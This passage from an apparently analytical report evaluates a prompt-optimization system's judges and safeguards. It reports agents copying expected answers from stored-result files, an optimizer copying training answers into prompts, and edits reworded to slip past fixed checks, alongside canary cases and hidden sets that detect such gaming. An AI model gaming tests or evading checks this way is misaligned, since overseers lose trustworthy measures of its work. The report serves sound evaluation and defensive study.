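| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar leak in user interfaces | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rubric changes brought no lasting gain. In the last round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording the same but made the judge write its reasons before its score, so that the reasons could affect the score. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%.

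The 9.3-point gain overstates the improvement because it is measured from round 5, which had the worst result. The final version matched only three more repositories than the original rubric, a gain of 5.6 points. Wahi found that rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case, so the new order probably did help on these repositories, but it may help less on others. If the new order changed the outcome on a quarter of the tested repositories, the standard error of the gain is 6.8 points, and neither gain is statistically significant.

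Asking a judge for its reasons before its score takes almost no effort, so it is still worth trying. OpenAI's format for judges lists the numerical result before the reasoning steps. A judge that fills in the fields in that order chooses a score before writing its reasons, although a model that reasons before it writes any output would be less affected.

A model produced most of the reference scores. Senior engineers scored 15 repositories. Wahi then tuned the model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to score the other 39. The judge might agree with many of the model's scores because both models miss the same faults.

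The judge's prompt reached 80% agreement on the small subset used for tuning but only 51.9% on all 54 repositories. Wahi gives the subset's size as 15 in one place and 10 in another. If the subset is part of the 54, agreement on the rest was 41% or 45%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which probably explains some of it. But most of the remaining labels came from the model, and the judge may also agree with the engineers more often than with that model.

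Wahi concludes that rewriting a rubric eventually stops helping and that constraining the output works better. Six rounds with one judge are weak evidence for such a general rule, and the research organization RAND had more success with rubrics. In tests with five language models, its single-rubric method reduced grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than complex pipelines did.

### Checks on each edit

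Wahi's optimization loop divides the work among several language models. One diagnoses failures on the training cases, another drafts an edit, and a third reviews the draft. A coordinating agent applies the edit only if the reviewer approves it and it passes a set of fixed checks, which the reviewer can't overrule.

One safeguard allows at most two edits to the instructions at a time, or five if the diagnosis calls for restructuring. This keeps each step small enough to inspect and undo. But a single edit can still delete an essential rule, and narrow rules can accumulate over many rounds.

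Another check allows only one new worked example at a time, which slows the copying of training cases into the prompt. Wahi also requires examples to be invented, free of real names and dates, and built around a general principle. The reviewer rejects any passage that repeats about ten consecutive words from a training case or contains a name that occurs in only one case. An answer key written as a list of short facts could pass the example limit and the repeated-word check, though the name check would catch some of its entries.

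A third check scans for instructions to open files, search, run commands or call other services. Such instructions can lead an agent to stored answers, or waste its time if it has no tools. The scan matches only phrases on its list, so an edit that words the same instruction differently will pass.

The last check before the review applies the edit to a trial copy of the prompt, confirms that a program can still parse it, and compares the output format it specifies with the old format. This would stop an edit that changes a JSON object to a list. However, the check does not cover the model's output, and in Han and Kim's experiments the model often broke a format rule that was still in the prompt.

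The company should therefore check the format of real outputs as well. Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations* recommends running rule-based checks on 10 to 30 fixed inputs and aiming for a 100% pass rate. This will catch frequent failures, but a prompt that breaks the format 5% of the time would still pass all 30 inputs in about one test out of five.

### Rejecting edits that lower the score

Wahi's system reruns the training cases after applying an edit. If the pass rate falls, the optimizer gets up to three attempts to fix the prompt, and if they fail, the system restores the old one. This catches edits that look sound but lower the pass rate, including one that would have cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

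The acceptance rule can't catch an edit that raises the score for the wrong reason, such as deleting correct tax rules to match a wrong label. Because the optimizer reads the same training cases that are used to score its edits, an edit can also pass by copying their answers. A stricter statistical rule would reject more edits that raise the score by chance, but it would still accept a large gain caused by a fault in the metric.

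Anthropic recommends a separate regression suite of tasks that the system already handles, with a pass rate near 100%. The suite can reveal damage to abilities that the search doesn't target. For the billing company, it might include questions about refunds while the search targets late fees.

### Cases that no honest answer can pass

In one of Wahi's contract suites, a faulty case required the agent to flag the period at the end of a standard sentence as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract supports that answer, but some agents gave it because they had found files of stored results in their workspace and copied the expected text. Agents with access to such files scored 100% on six suites, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% without access.

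Wahi now plants an impossible case in each suite, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The method can detect a leak even if nobody knows how the answers got out. It doesn't detect other exploits, such as filling explanations with a judge's favorite terms, and an agent that copied answers selectively could avoid it. A very lenient judge might also pass an honest answer to the impossible case, so a perfect score could result from the judge's leniency rather than a leak.

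The impossible case should stay out of the training set. Otherwise, the optimizer will receive the same failure report in every round and may add a useless rule to fix it. The case should also be tracked separately from the score, since its only purpose is to raise an alarm.

### A hidden test set that returns only a number

Wahi's system sets aside about a fifth of the cases in larger suites. The optimizer never receives these cases, and the coordinating agent reads only their overall pass rate after each round. It raises a warning if the training score rises but that pass rate doesn't. The warning can reveal a prompt that works only on the training cases, but not one that exploits the metric.

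The hidden sets were also small. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi used no hidden set for those. The specifications limit hidden sets to between four and eight cases, although Wahi reports 19 for the largest suite. With eight cases, the warning isn't very reliable. If an edit truly fixes 15% of answers and breaks 5%, the hidden score will stay the same or fall about 42% of the time.

On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement generalized. But 10.5 points is a net gain of only two cases. Even if the new prompt fixed two cases and broke none, two changed cases would both be fixes one time in four if fixes and breaks were equally likely.

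### Thirteen rejections in about fifty rounds

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The score fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

Wahi calls each of these a corrupted or harmful change that the checks prevented, but the counts don't fully support that. The two edits with too many examples broke the check's limit of one per edit, but the optimizer's instructions allowed three. Wahi also credits a human audit with catching the placeholder. The impossible case revealed that agents were reading stored answers, which is useful to know but doesn't show that a prompt edit was harmful.

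The clearest successes are the rejections of the six edits that lowered the score. All six had passed the fixed checks and the reviewing model, so reading the text hadn't revealed the problem. However, any search that keeps a new prompt only if it scores at least as well as the old one would also have rejected them. The best evidence for the additional checks is therefore the three edits about tools, but Wahi doesn't report how those edits would have affected the score.

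No controlled comparison isolates the effect of each safeguard. Such a study would run the same searches with one safeguard switched off at a time, then have people grade the final prompts on new cases. Wahi's counts show how often the checks intervened, but not how many harmful edits the checks missed or how many good ones they rejected.

### What the safeguards cost

The fixed checks use very little computation. In one cycle on the largest suite, the models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose failures, write an edit and review it, while running the cases took about 45 million. Rejecting a bad edit before running the cases therefore saves nearly all the computation needed to test it. None of the safeguards triggered in that run.

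Strict limits on edits or length may also block real gains. They could have slowed or prevented GEPA's large improvement on HotpotQA, which came from a much longer prompt. The first rewrite of a poor seed is often the most valuable, so the company could allow large changes at the start and smaller ones later. TextReg's length check is more flexible because it only advises the optimizer.

Fixed checks can also become targets. When a check rejects an edit, Wahi's system gives the optimizer the exact reason and allows up to three attempts. The optimizer may remove the problem or only reword the text so that the check no longer detects it. Wahi acknowledges that the same applies to the reviewing model. An edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better suited to that reviewer.

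Fixed checks are certainly harder to persuade than judges, but a search can still exploit them, as one did with the fixed rule that gave unreadable ratings a 3. That example weakens Wahi's argument that fixed checks are safer because an optimizer can't learn or persuade them.

### Reading the prompt

A person should read the winning prompt before anyone uses it. Copied answers are often easy to spot, as with the answer key in the research agent's prompt, but specific details aren't always a fault. Wahi suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every evaluation case. A late fee taken from the company's price list would pass this test, while a threshold that the optimizer inferred from three failed examples would not, even if both rules used the same number. The prompt doesn't show where a number came from, so the reader may need the company's records to tell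 the two apart.

It is much harder to predict what a prompt will do. SkillOpt's rule about qualifiers sounded harmless but lowered the score on new questions. In Melcer and colleagues' study, adding a false statement about logic puzzles raised accuracy.

The position of an instruction can matter too. One of Wahi's prompts told an agent to read a reference file, and four test cases timed out when the agent had no tools. The optimizer added a plain instruction further down not to use unavailable tools, which fixed only two of the cases. It then moved the instruction to the top and stated that it took priority. This version fixed all four, though its content was nearly the same. Someone reading the earlier version could reasonably have expected it to work.

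Reviewers need to read outputs as well as the prompt, especially outputs that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some of the transcripts. If a reviewer deletes a suspicious passage, as Biddulph and Carroll did with known exploits, the shortened prompt is a new candidate and needs its own test.
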